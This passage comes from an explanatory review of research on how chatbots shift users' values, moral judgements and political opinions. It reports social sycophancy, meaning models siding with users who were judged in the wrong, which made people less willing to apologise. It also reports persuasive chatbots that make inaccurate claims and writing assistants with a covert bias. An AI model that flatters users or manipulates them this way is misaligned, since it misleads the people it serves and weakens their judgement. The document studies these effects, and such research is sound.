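The three dilemmas came from real Reddit posts. The first concerned the job offer in another city. In the second, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old pays half his household's rent, does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability, and has just signed a lease two hours away. After the fixed opening message, participants could ask the chatbot anything. They could move on after five messages and had ten minutes at most.

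The shift towards personal focus described for ChatGPT (0.43 points, d = 0.51) also appeared with Claude (0.38 points, d = 0.46) and Gemini (0.31 points, d = 0.37). The study was too small to show whether the three products' effects differed. The average ChatGPT user moved about as far as Ben did. All four groups started on the social side of zero, and the three that chatted finished the round on the personal side.

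Most of the change was in Self-Enhancement. Self-Transcendence fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points before adjustment for how generously people rated portraits in general. So participants rated achievement and influence more highly but showed little sign of caring less about others.

By the follow-up, the three groups had lost between 0.198 and 0.265 points. Each drop was statistically significant, which is better evidence of fading than finding no difference from the control group. Rahman and colleagues explain the fading with older research showing that recently activated ideas have extra influence for a while. A brief change can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts, as Ana would if she signed her contract the same evening.

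To explain why people moved towards personal focus, Rahman and colleagues point to earlier audits in which commercial models' answers reflected values typical of Western, educated and wealthy populations, who put more weight on autonomy and achievement. That would explain why three companies' products had similar effects. But the researchers don't report how much of each reply was about the career and how much was about the partner. The chatbots may have devoted more of their replies to personal interests, or people who spend longer on a stranger's dilemma may simply come to sympathize with the stranger's ambitions.

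The control group read about 350 words of AI-written text that restated the considerations in the post without adding new ones, whereas the live chatbots could add considerations and answer questions. Chatting also took nearly four minutes longer than reading. The study therefore can't separate the effects of dialogue, new content and extra time to think, or show that a conversation has more effect than reading the same content.

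That round also had no group without AI text. The published figures therefore understate the total influence of AI if the fixed list itself moved readers towards personal focus, and overstate it if the list moved them towards social focus.

### Traces in the advice

Participants wrote their advice themselves, with pasting disabled, and Rahman and colleagues looked for traces of the conversation in it. Because any two texts about a job offer will share some words, they compared each person's advice both with the messages that person had received and with messages someone else had received from the same model about the same dilemma.

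The advice shared more content words with the person's own conversation. The difference was 6.5% of the advice's distinct content words for ChatGPT, 6.8% for Claude and 5.2% for Gemini, or about three words in every 50. The longest shared sequence averaged one or two content words, so people weren't copying sentences. The advice was also closer in meaning to the person's own conversation, as measured by computer.

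Some of those words may have come from the participant, since the measure doesn't show who introduced them. If Ben types that he is worried about resentment, the chatbot will probably use the word in its reply, and it will count as overlap when he puts it in his advice. The degree of overlap also didn't explain how far a person's values moved.

The researchers didn't score which course of action the advice favoured, so we don't know whether people whose personal focus had risen were more likely to tell the 23-year-old to move out.

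The conversations also didn't make people detectably more alike. People could still have shifted together, since moving by the same amount in the same direction would leave the differences between them unchanged. In a two-dimensional map of the advice by meaning, the choice of dilemma explained 81% of the variation, and a person's group explained 0.6%. People's rankings of their values didn't converge either.

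Compared with the control group, people did become more alike by the last round in one respect, which was how sharply they separated the values they cared about most from those they cared about least. Part of that contrast arose because people in the control group had become less alike. A study of this size could have missed small amounts of convergence, and one short conversation is a weak test of the worry that a few companies' models will make moral language uniform.

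### How often chatbots take the user's side

Ben was advising a stranger, whereas someone who has quarrelled with her own sister may hope to hear that she was right, and a chatbot trained to please may tell her so. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive approval of the user's actions, views or self-image. It can occur even when the chatbot contradicts the user, for example by telling someone who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

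To find out how common this is, the researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts. They labelled the replies using a language model they had checked against human raters. The endorsement rate is the share of approvals among replies that explicitly approve or disapprove of the user's action.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, a figure better read as percentage points. An earlier version of the study with fewer experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the rates for 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of the replies that took a side, while the models did so at rates of 77% to 94%. The models therefore endorsed users at least about twice as often as people did.

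However, most replies took no explicit side, so the researchers set aside between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and just over two thirds of the human ones. When they counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, most models still exceeded the human rate, but Qwen and the small model Mistral-7B didn't.

Another set of prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives a range from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The human rate is 0% only because the researchers selected the posts that way, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would score higher.

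The remaining prompts described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side. The team ran these tests in 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates may well have changed. The rates don't measure how agreement affects people.

### A pregnancy at Christmas

In the first experiment with people, 804 participants each imagined having written one of four posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one, you and your wife have just learned that she is six weeks pregnant, and you are spending Christmas at your brother's house. His wife had a miscarriage three weeks ago. You quietly tell your parents. Your siblings notice that your wife feels sick and isn't drinking, so you tell them too and ask them to keep it to themselves. Your brother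 tells his wife, who cries for the rest of Christmas.

Some participants read a reply saying they were not in the wrong. It said they had tried to be considerate, that emotions can be unpredictable, and that they shouldn't feel guilty for wanting to celebrate. Others read a reply saying they were in the wrong because they could have waited and told the parents in private. It called their actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity might be why the sister-in-law wasn't closer to the family.

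The agreeable reply was GPT-4o's own answer to the post. For the critical reply, the researchers had the same model rewrite that answer to reach the forum's verdict. The agreeable reply presents the miscarriage as something the poster has already taken into account, while the critical one presents it as the reason the poster should have waited.

Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an agreeable reply than after a critical one, along with the results of the two later experiments. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

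| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
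| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody received the letters.

In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the tone of the chatbot's replies. Some people read a neutral, machine-like version and others a warm one that opened with "Hey there". Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. A developer therefore probably couldn't reduce a flattering chatbot's influence just by making it sound colder.

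In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that another person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. AI had written all the replies, and the texts were the same under both labels. People trusted the supposed human more, especially morally (by 1.09 points), but the agreeable reply influenced them about equally under either label. Telling readers that a reply comes from AI therefore seems unlikely to protect them from its influence.

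The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. This is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to see the adviser that way. Some people may have called a reply objective because it had convinced them.

### Conflicts that people brought themselves

For the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues recruited people who remembered a conflict that closely resembled one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or visiting an ex's art show without telling a partner. They turned away about half the volunteers for lack of such a memory. The remaining 800 discussed their conflict with a chatbot over eight rounds.

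This time the chatbot was instructed to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one version, and as the opposite in the other. That makes it more like the directive chatbots than the paper's title suggests, except that its position depended on who was using it. The agreeable version would have defended the sibling just as readily if the sibling had told the story.

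The chatbot version that endorsed users behaved much like the chatbots people already used. GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations to continue. The critical version did not resemble any of these existing chatbots.

When asked how much they were in the right, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot gave an average rating of about 5.2 out of 7, compared with about 4.2 for people who had talked to the other chatbot. If the two groups were roughly equal in size, the published margins of error imply an effect of d = 0.6 on how right people felt and 0.26 on their willingness to repair. Participants were randomly assigned, so the difference between the chatbots very probably caused these effects.

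But the experiment can't show how much of the gap the flattery caused. Participants didn't rate their conduct before the conversation, and there was no group with a neutral chatbot or with no chatbot. If people would have given 5.2 without any conversation, then the agreeable chatbot changed nothing and the critical one caused the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline. They had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which is a good reason to distrust a neutral chatbot as a control but doesn't explain the lack of a group with no chatbot.

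*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary published with the study in *Science*, summarizes the study as finding that sycophantic AI "distorts social judgments and behaviors". In the Christmas case, the forum's verdict provides at least some standard for judging distortion. The live chats had no such standard, because the researchers deliberately sought conflicts in which both sides had a case. The critical chatbot was meant to find fault with everyone, so some of its users must have blamed themselves too much, and a lower score wasn't always more accurate.

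An exploratory analysis of the conversations hints at how the effect arises. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person less often, and fewer than one in ten of its replies raised that person's point of view. This result bears most directly on moral perception, since a user who never thinks about why her brother was hurt has less reason to apologize. But it describes only the chatbot's text, because nobody asked participants what they had noticed about the other person.

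### Why ratings reward agreement

In all three experiments, people rated the agreeable replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. If developers train on such ratings, the preference model will learn to score agreement higher.

Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a chatbot much more likely to agree with users. Suppose two answers to the Christmas question are equally clear, and raters choose the agreeable one 55 times out of 100. The usual formula for preference models then scores the agreeable answer about 0.2 points higher. Developers commonly train the chatbot to raise its score, with a penalty of adjustable strength that keeps it close to the original model. At a strength of 0.1, training would in theory multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would then agree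 about 88% of the time.

Developers can counteract flattery by rewarding candour elsewhere in training, but they have sometimes encouraged it instead. The Decoder reports that former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said developers deliberately trained chatbots to flatter users after people reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

These results apply less directly to training than they seem to, because participants were judging advice about themselves or about someone they were pretending to be. Paid raters have less at stake, so the bias seems more likely to enter training through thumbs-up clicks from the people who asked for the advice. Unlike the reward for influence in the formal theory, this bias doesn't require anyone's values to change.

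### Which humans should a chatbot resemble?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University discussed the study in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, published in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences, but objects to the human baseline. In a passage reproduced in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not show how people treat each other in daily life, where they flatter too. Meng adds that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

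Cheng and colleagues replied in the same issue, also under the heading *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. They say the right comparison depends on whether people expect a chatbot to act as an adviser, neutral outsider, editor or assistant, and that users often want several of these roles at once. They had compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the conflict, because many people regard AI as neutral. Paid online workers gave similar results. They say it is an open question whether a user's friends would agree with her more or less often than strangers do.

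Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots are unusually agreeable. It matters much less for the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and needed no human baseline. Even if friends flatter as much as GPT-4o, flattery from a chatbot could still make someone less willing to apologize. But a friend, unlike a chatbot, may know the sister-in-law and have to see her again.

### A change of emphasis and a verdict

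Both groups of researchers found that people favoured themselves more after talking to a chatbot, but Rahman and colleagues measured people's general priorities, while Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged a particular act. These are not necessarily the same effect, since someone may value achievement more and still believe that he owes his brother an apology.

A person can also feel justified for unselfish reasons. In another of Cheng's dilemmas, a mother berates her sister for getting angry with the mother's teenage daughter, who had refused to cook dinner. A chatbot could strengthen the mother's conviction that she was right by appealing to her duty to protect her child, which falls under social focus on Schwartz's circle.

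The effect sizes don't show which influence is stronger, either. Rahman's figure of up to 0.51 is the difference between a conversation and a page of AI text. Cheng's figure of 0.6 for how right users felt they were in live chats is the difference between two chatbots taking opposite sides, so a large part of it could come from the critical chatbot.

The two teams also handled the user's own opinion differently. In Rahman's study, everyone opened with the same neutral question so that the chatbot wouldn't simply agree with what a participant already thought. Cheng's participants told their own side of the story first. An ordinary user in a quarrel also starts with their own side, and receives the kind of selective list that Rahman's participants did. Neither experiment measured the combined effect of these two influences.

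The shift Rahman found disappeared within one session. Cheng and colleagues measured effects only straight after the reply or conversation, so the self-justifying view of a conflict may fade just as fast. It could still have lasting consequences if a user who had been about to apologize now doesn't.

### Several weeks of use

In Stanford's (2026) account of the study, Myra Cheng worries that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. Researchers can't test that with a single conversation, but some have begun to follow people for longer.

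Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In one, participants talked every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. This design includes both comparisons missing from Cheng's live experiment, but it measured how people felt about their relationships. The paper reports that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. That could make someone slower to patch up a quarrel without changing their view of who was to blame.

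Kirk and colleagues studied the psychological effects of AI companionship in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They then assigned 2,028 British adults to different levels of relationship-seeking, with conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. The trial did not focus on moral change, but research on that subject needs the same comparison between one conversation and about 20, because it can show whether small shifts add up or wear off as people get used to the chatbot.

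OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial, led by Cathy Fang. Its main outcome measures were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models over time, describes related work in which Luettgau and colleagues had people talk with an AI for 20 minutes. Participants later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. This is evidence that chatbots influence what people do, but not that they change people's values, since someone may take such advice because it serves a goal she already had.

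None of these trials had moral change as its stated subject, so they don't show whether Rahman's brief shift would build up over a month or whether repeated agreement would make people permanently more willing to excuse themselves. Researchers could test both with Ibrahim's design by adding Schwartz's questionnaire at the start and end, and asking participants a few weeks later whether they had made up with the person they quarrelled with.

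## Experiments on political opinions and factual beliefs

Most experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. They are far larger than the experiments on moral judgement, and some researchers followed up with participants months later. Several also varied the chatbot's methods to find out why it persuades. But it is harder to tell what a changed opinion about housing or immigration implies for a person's values, or for what they notice.

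### From conspiracy theories to elections

Much of this work grew out of an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and then had GPT-4 argue against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. This result challenged the view of many psychologists that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts could do little to change them. The arguments may have worked because believers had rarely heard anyone answer their particular reasons. The change was in factual belief, however, and a person can stop believing that the moon landing was faked without changing any of her values.

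Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, applied the method to political opinions on a much larger scale. They had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. On average, the chatbots raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

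Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. This is better evidence that dialogue matters than the thinking-partner experiment by Rahman and colleagues, which couldn't show that it does. But nine minutes of conversation also contain much more material than 200 words, which may explain some of the advantage.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for election candidates in three countries, including the United States and Poland. The conversations changed participants' attitudes and voting intentions in all three (Berkman Klein Center, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The results may not carry over to a real campaign because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

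### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Chatbots told to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction to persuade.

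The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This correlation doesn't establish that the claims caused the persuasion, because a chatbot that makes more claims may differ in other ways.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI's replies to about 50 words and delayed each one by about 90 seconds, to match the debaters' replies. With these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared. Because the limits also changed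 the length and speed of the replies, the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of the number of claims. But the result makes a special gift for rhetoric an unlikely explanation for the AI's advantage.

Personalization seems to matter less than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on conversations labelled with details such as age and party. On average, this added 0.43 points. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had found a larger effect. In that study, 900 Americans had short structured debates, each against GPT-4 or another participant, and some of the opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. People who debated GPT-4 with this information moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent,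 on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who debated a human without it. GPT-4 without the information did not differ significantly from a human without it.

That 0.36 is about 9% of the length of the scale, but part of it may come from the informed GPT-4 keeping people from becoming more convinced of the side they were assigned, rather than changing their minds. Salvi and colleagues had told participants which side to argue, and in every other condition people tended to end up more convinced of that side. The estimate also comes from only 150 debates with the informed model, and the effect was not statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's estimate deserves more weight because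 it is much more precise. However, none of these teams tested a chatbot that could draw on months of a user's private conversations.

Developers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The effect of the big commercial models rose by only 0.63 points.

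The scoring model has the same role as the preference model in ordinary chatbot training, except that it predicts a change of opinion instead of a rater's approval. So a developer who wants a chatbot to influence its users can reward changes of opinion directly, and doesn't need a large model.

### Persuasive and less accurate

Of the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, 81% were accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

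The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made a larger number of false claims but was no more persuasive. A model set up to produce many claims probably runs out of good ones and then produces false ones.

Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had made things up (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

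Models may also make more errors when arguing for one side. Nature Asia reports that in Lin's election experiments, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that the models have more information about some positions than others, which would produce uneven errors even when they are instructed to be truthful.

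### Writing with a model's words

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect sizes were small, 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

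Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations for the shift in opinion. The suggestions may have given people new arguments, people may have deferred to an assistant that most of them considered knowledgeable, or they may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, as self-perception theory predicts. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas new arguments alone would probably have changed their views gradually.

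The same group ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues). Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those whose assistant suggested arguments in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. This suggests that seeing an argument while writing has an effect beyond that of simply reading it.

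About 30% of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had surveyed the participants' opinions weeks earlier and found that those with the assistant had since moved towards its side, while the control group had not. They measured opinions only in the short term, so they don't know how long the shift lasts.

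In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the suggestions work by analysing 1,291 writing sessions about social media and interviewing 19 other writers as they watched replays of their own sessions. Many writers had stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. One said, "I wouldn't have thought of these things like 'misinformation' or 'hate speech' by myself."

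Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning it in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds when only the words they wrote themselves were counted. Part of this association must come from the writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continues whatever the person has already begun. But the assistant also influenced the writers' choice of topics. The researchers randomly decided which side each assistant took, and people with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness.

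### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither made a detectable difference, and the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

A short warning reduced a chatbot's influence on people's political opinions in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. Their opinions changed 48% less than those of people who saw no warning. Also telling people which side the model would take added no detectable protection.

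The warning may have protected people slightly more than measured. The model usually argued against a person's first answer, so part of the change in answers was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent.

One plausible reason for the difference is that people arguing with a chatbot can tell its arguments from their own, whereas writers who have worked a suggestion into their own paragraph may no longer be able to. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two settings directly, and the studies also differed in topic and in the wording of their warnings.

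In Cheng's experiments on flattery, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not protect them. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked because it was about motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which studied ChatGPT's attempts to correct misconceptions about economics, is consistent with this explanation. But it also shows that a warning can make people resist a correct argument. A warning about hidden instructions would also be false for most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel, because nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them.

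### Why persuasion and mediation are different claims

Persuasion moves someone's opinion towards the position a message argues for. Mediation changes how a situation appears to her, whether or not the technology takes a position. A rating from 0 to 100 can't distinguish the two.

Suppose Nadia is asked about a plan to build flats on a local park. She cares about rents, with a weight of 0.6, and green space, with a weight of 0.4. She isn't sure how the flats would affect rents, so she scores the plan 50 out of 100 on rents, and she scores it 20 on green space. Her support is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. A conversation with a chatbot then raises it to 47, a shift close to the average in Hackenburg's experiments. Any of the changes in the table would produce that result.

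| What the conversation changed | Rents | Green space | Neighbours who may have to move away | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 × 50 | 0.4 × 20 | not considered | 38 |
| A belief: flats lower rents more than she thought | 0.6 × 65 | 0.4 × 20 | not considered | 47 |
| Her priorities: rents matter more than she thought | 0.9 × 50 | 0.1 × 20 | not considered | 47 |
| What she notices: families on her street can't afford to stay | 0.45 × 50 | 0.3 × 20 | 0.25 × 74 | 47 |

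In the second row, Nadia's values haven't changed, and if the claim about rents is true, her opinion is now better informed. In the last row, she still cares about rents and green space in the same proportion, but her moral perception has changed. Real people's opinions don't divide this neatly, and one conversation could produce all three kinds of change. But a researcher who records only the 38 and the 47 can't tell which kind occurred.

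The evidence on political opinions mostly suggests that chatbots change people's factual beliefs more than their values. Chatbots persuade best when they supply many factual claims. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbot versions people said they learned most from also tended to change their attitudes most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in two experiments. However, people also report learning a lot from false claims, and a new fact can draw their attention to something they had overlooked.

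The writing experiments come closer to mediation. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and wrote against it. The assistant had supplied the points to be argued about, though it hadn't persuaded the writer. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the finding that newspapers influence which issues people think about more than what people think of those issues.

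Researchers could tell apart the kinds of change in the table by asking people, before and after a conversation, what they believe the plan would do, how much each consideration matters to them, and what comes to mind when they think about it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) instead compares how people's opinions change after talking with an AI to how they change in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. A close match would be some evidence that the AI had informed people rather than merely pushed them toward a view, but it wouldn't show whether their beliefs or their priorities had changed.

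### How long the effects last, and what people do

In the experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, with participants contacted again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the changes produced by a single conversation with a chatbot did not last.

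Belief in conspiracy theories seems to have drifted back toward its original level less than political opinions did. A person who has learned that a piece of evidence was fake has little reason to trust it again, whereas people hear new arguments about tax or immigration every week. If this explains the difference, a change in someone's moral view of a particular quarrel might last longer when the chatbot corrected a mistake than when it only changed the emphasis.

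Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, chatbots asked nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to give their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

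The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. So the chatbots largely got people to act on opinions they already held. However, all the strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation with attitude change hard to detect.

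The result was similar with real money in the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. Maier and colleagues had found no significant effect on donations when ChatGPT had no instructions to persuade. The instructions may explain the difference, although giving away part of £1 is also easier than giving away part of £97. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

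### The case that real-world effects are small

Even if all these experiments are sound, there are reasons to doubt that chatbots will change public opinion much. The researchers paid people to take part, but outside a study almost anyone can end the conversation. Salvi and colleagues cite 59 randomized experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* notes that committed partisans are unlikely to seek out a chatbot that contradicts them.

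The follow-up figures also support the sceptics. If one voter in ten had a conversation as effective as those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, average opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first, and the shift would shrink to 0.2 points some months later. These estimates assume no opposing persuasion, but rival campaigns would use chatbots too, and their effects might largely cancel out. Most of the persuasion experiments present each person with only one chatbot's case, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain after a reply from the other side.

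Hackenburg and colleagues partly answer the point about pay. Their participants could stop after two exchanges without losing any money, but continued for seven on average. However, the participants had already agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers regard voluntary attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion.

For elections, the sceptics are probably right about a single conversation, though a fifth of a point could still decide a very close vote. Their case is weaker for moral advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage wants an answer and will read it. If she comes back every week, an effect that fades between conversations could be renewed, although nobody has shown that it would be. There is also no rival campaign to counter the chatbot's influence. The similar shifts with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the thinking-partner study may suggest that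 the leading chatbots share a slant. If they do, switching to another one won't cancel it, though friends and relatives might if she still asks for their advice.

### Which findings carry over to moral views

The findings on writing assistants apply most directly to moral perception, because they concern what people bring up and because the death penalty is a moral question. A chatbot that helps someone draft a message to her brother is likely to influence which of his actions she mentions. People are probably also poorly aware of how AI influences their moral perception. Most of Jakesch's participants thought a one-sided assistant was balanced, and Krügel's participants underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had affected their judgments about the trolley problem.

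The moral experiments followed participants for about two weeks at most. A political effect can be clear after a month and nearly gone after five to ten months, so the effects Lyu and Teng found at two weeks could also fade almost completely later.

The size of the political effects can't be used to estimate the size of moral ones. A nine-point shift on a statement about housing can't be converted into a change in value priorities, and much of it may reflect new beliefs about what a policy would do. Factual claims may also matter less for moral questions. Whether to forgive a friend depends on few facts that a chatbot could look up, and in Krügel's second experiment, ChatGPT's recommendation influenced people about as much without arguments as with them. The petition results don't show that chatbots can make people act against their values, since most of the additional signatures came from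 people who already agreed with the cause.

Persuasive chatbots would probably also be one-sided about private life, but checking their claims would reveal less of that one-sidedness. When Leila asked about the evening her friend Tom cancelled, a chatbot could have described his messages without saying anything false and still not suggested that she ask whether something was wrong at home.

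## Surveys and records of real conversations

The experiments show how chatbots affect people whom researchers have paid to talk with them. To learn how many people take moral questions to a chatbot on their own, and what it tells them, researchers have to survey users or look at their conversations.

### Who asks for moral advice

Some surveys measure related uses of chatbots, but not their effect on users' moral perceptions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that one in ten of 5,119 American adults used chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five of those under 30. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary, cites research in which one in eight adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice.

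These figures could overestimate or underestimate moral advice-seeking. Someone who wants comfort after a breakup may never ask whether they behaved badly. Someone else may ask for help wording a message to their brother and also get a view of what they owe him, without thinking of this as support.

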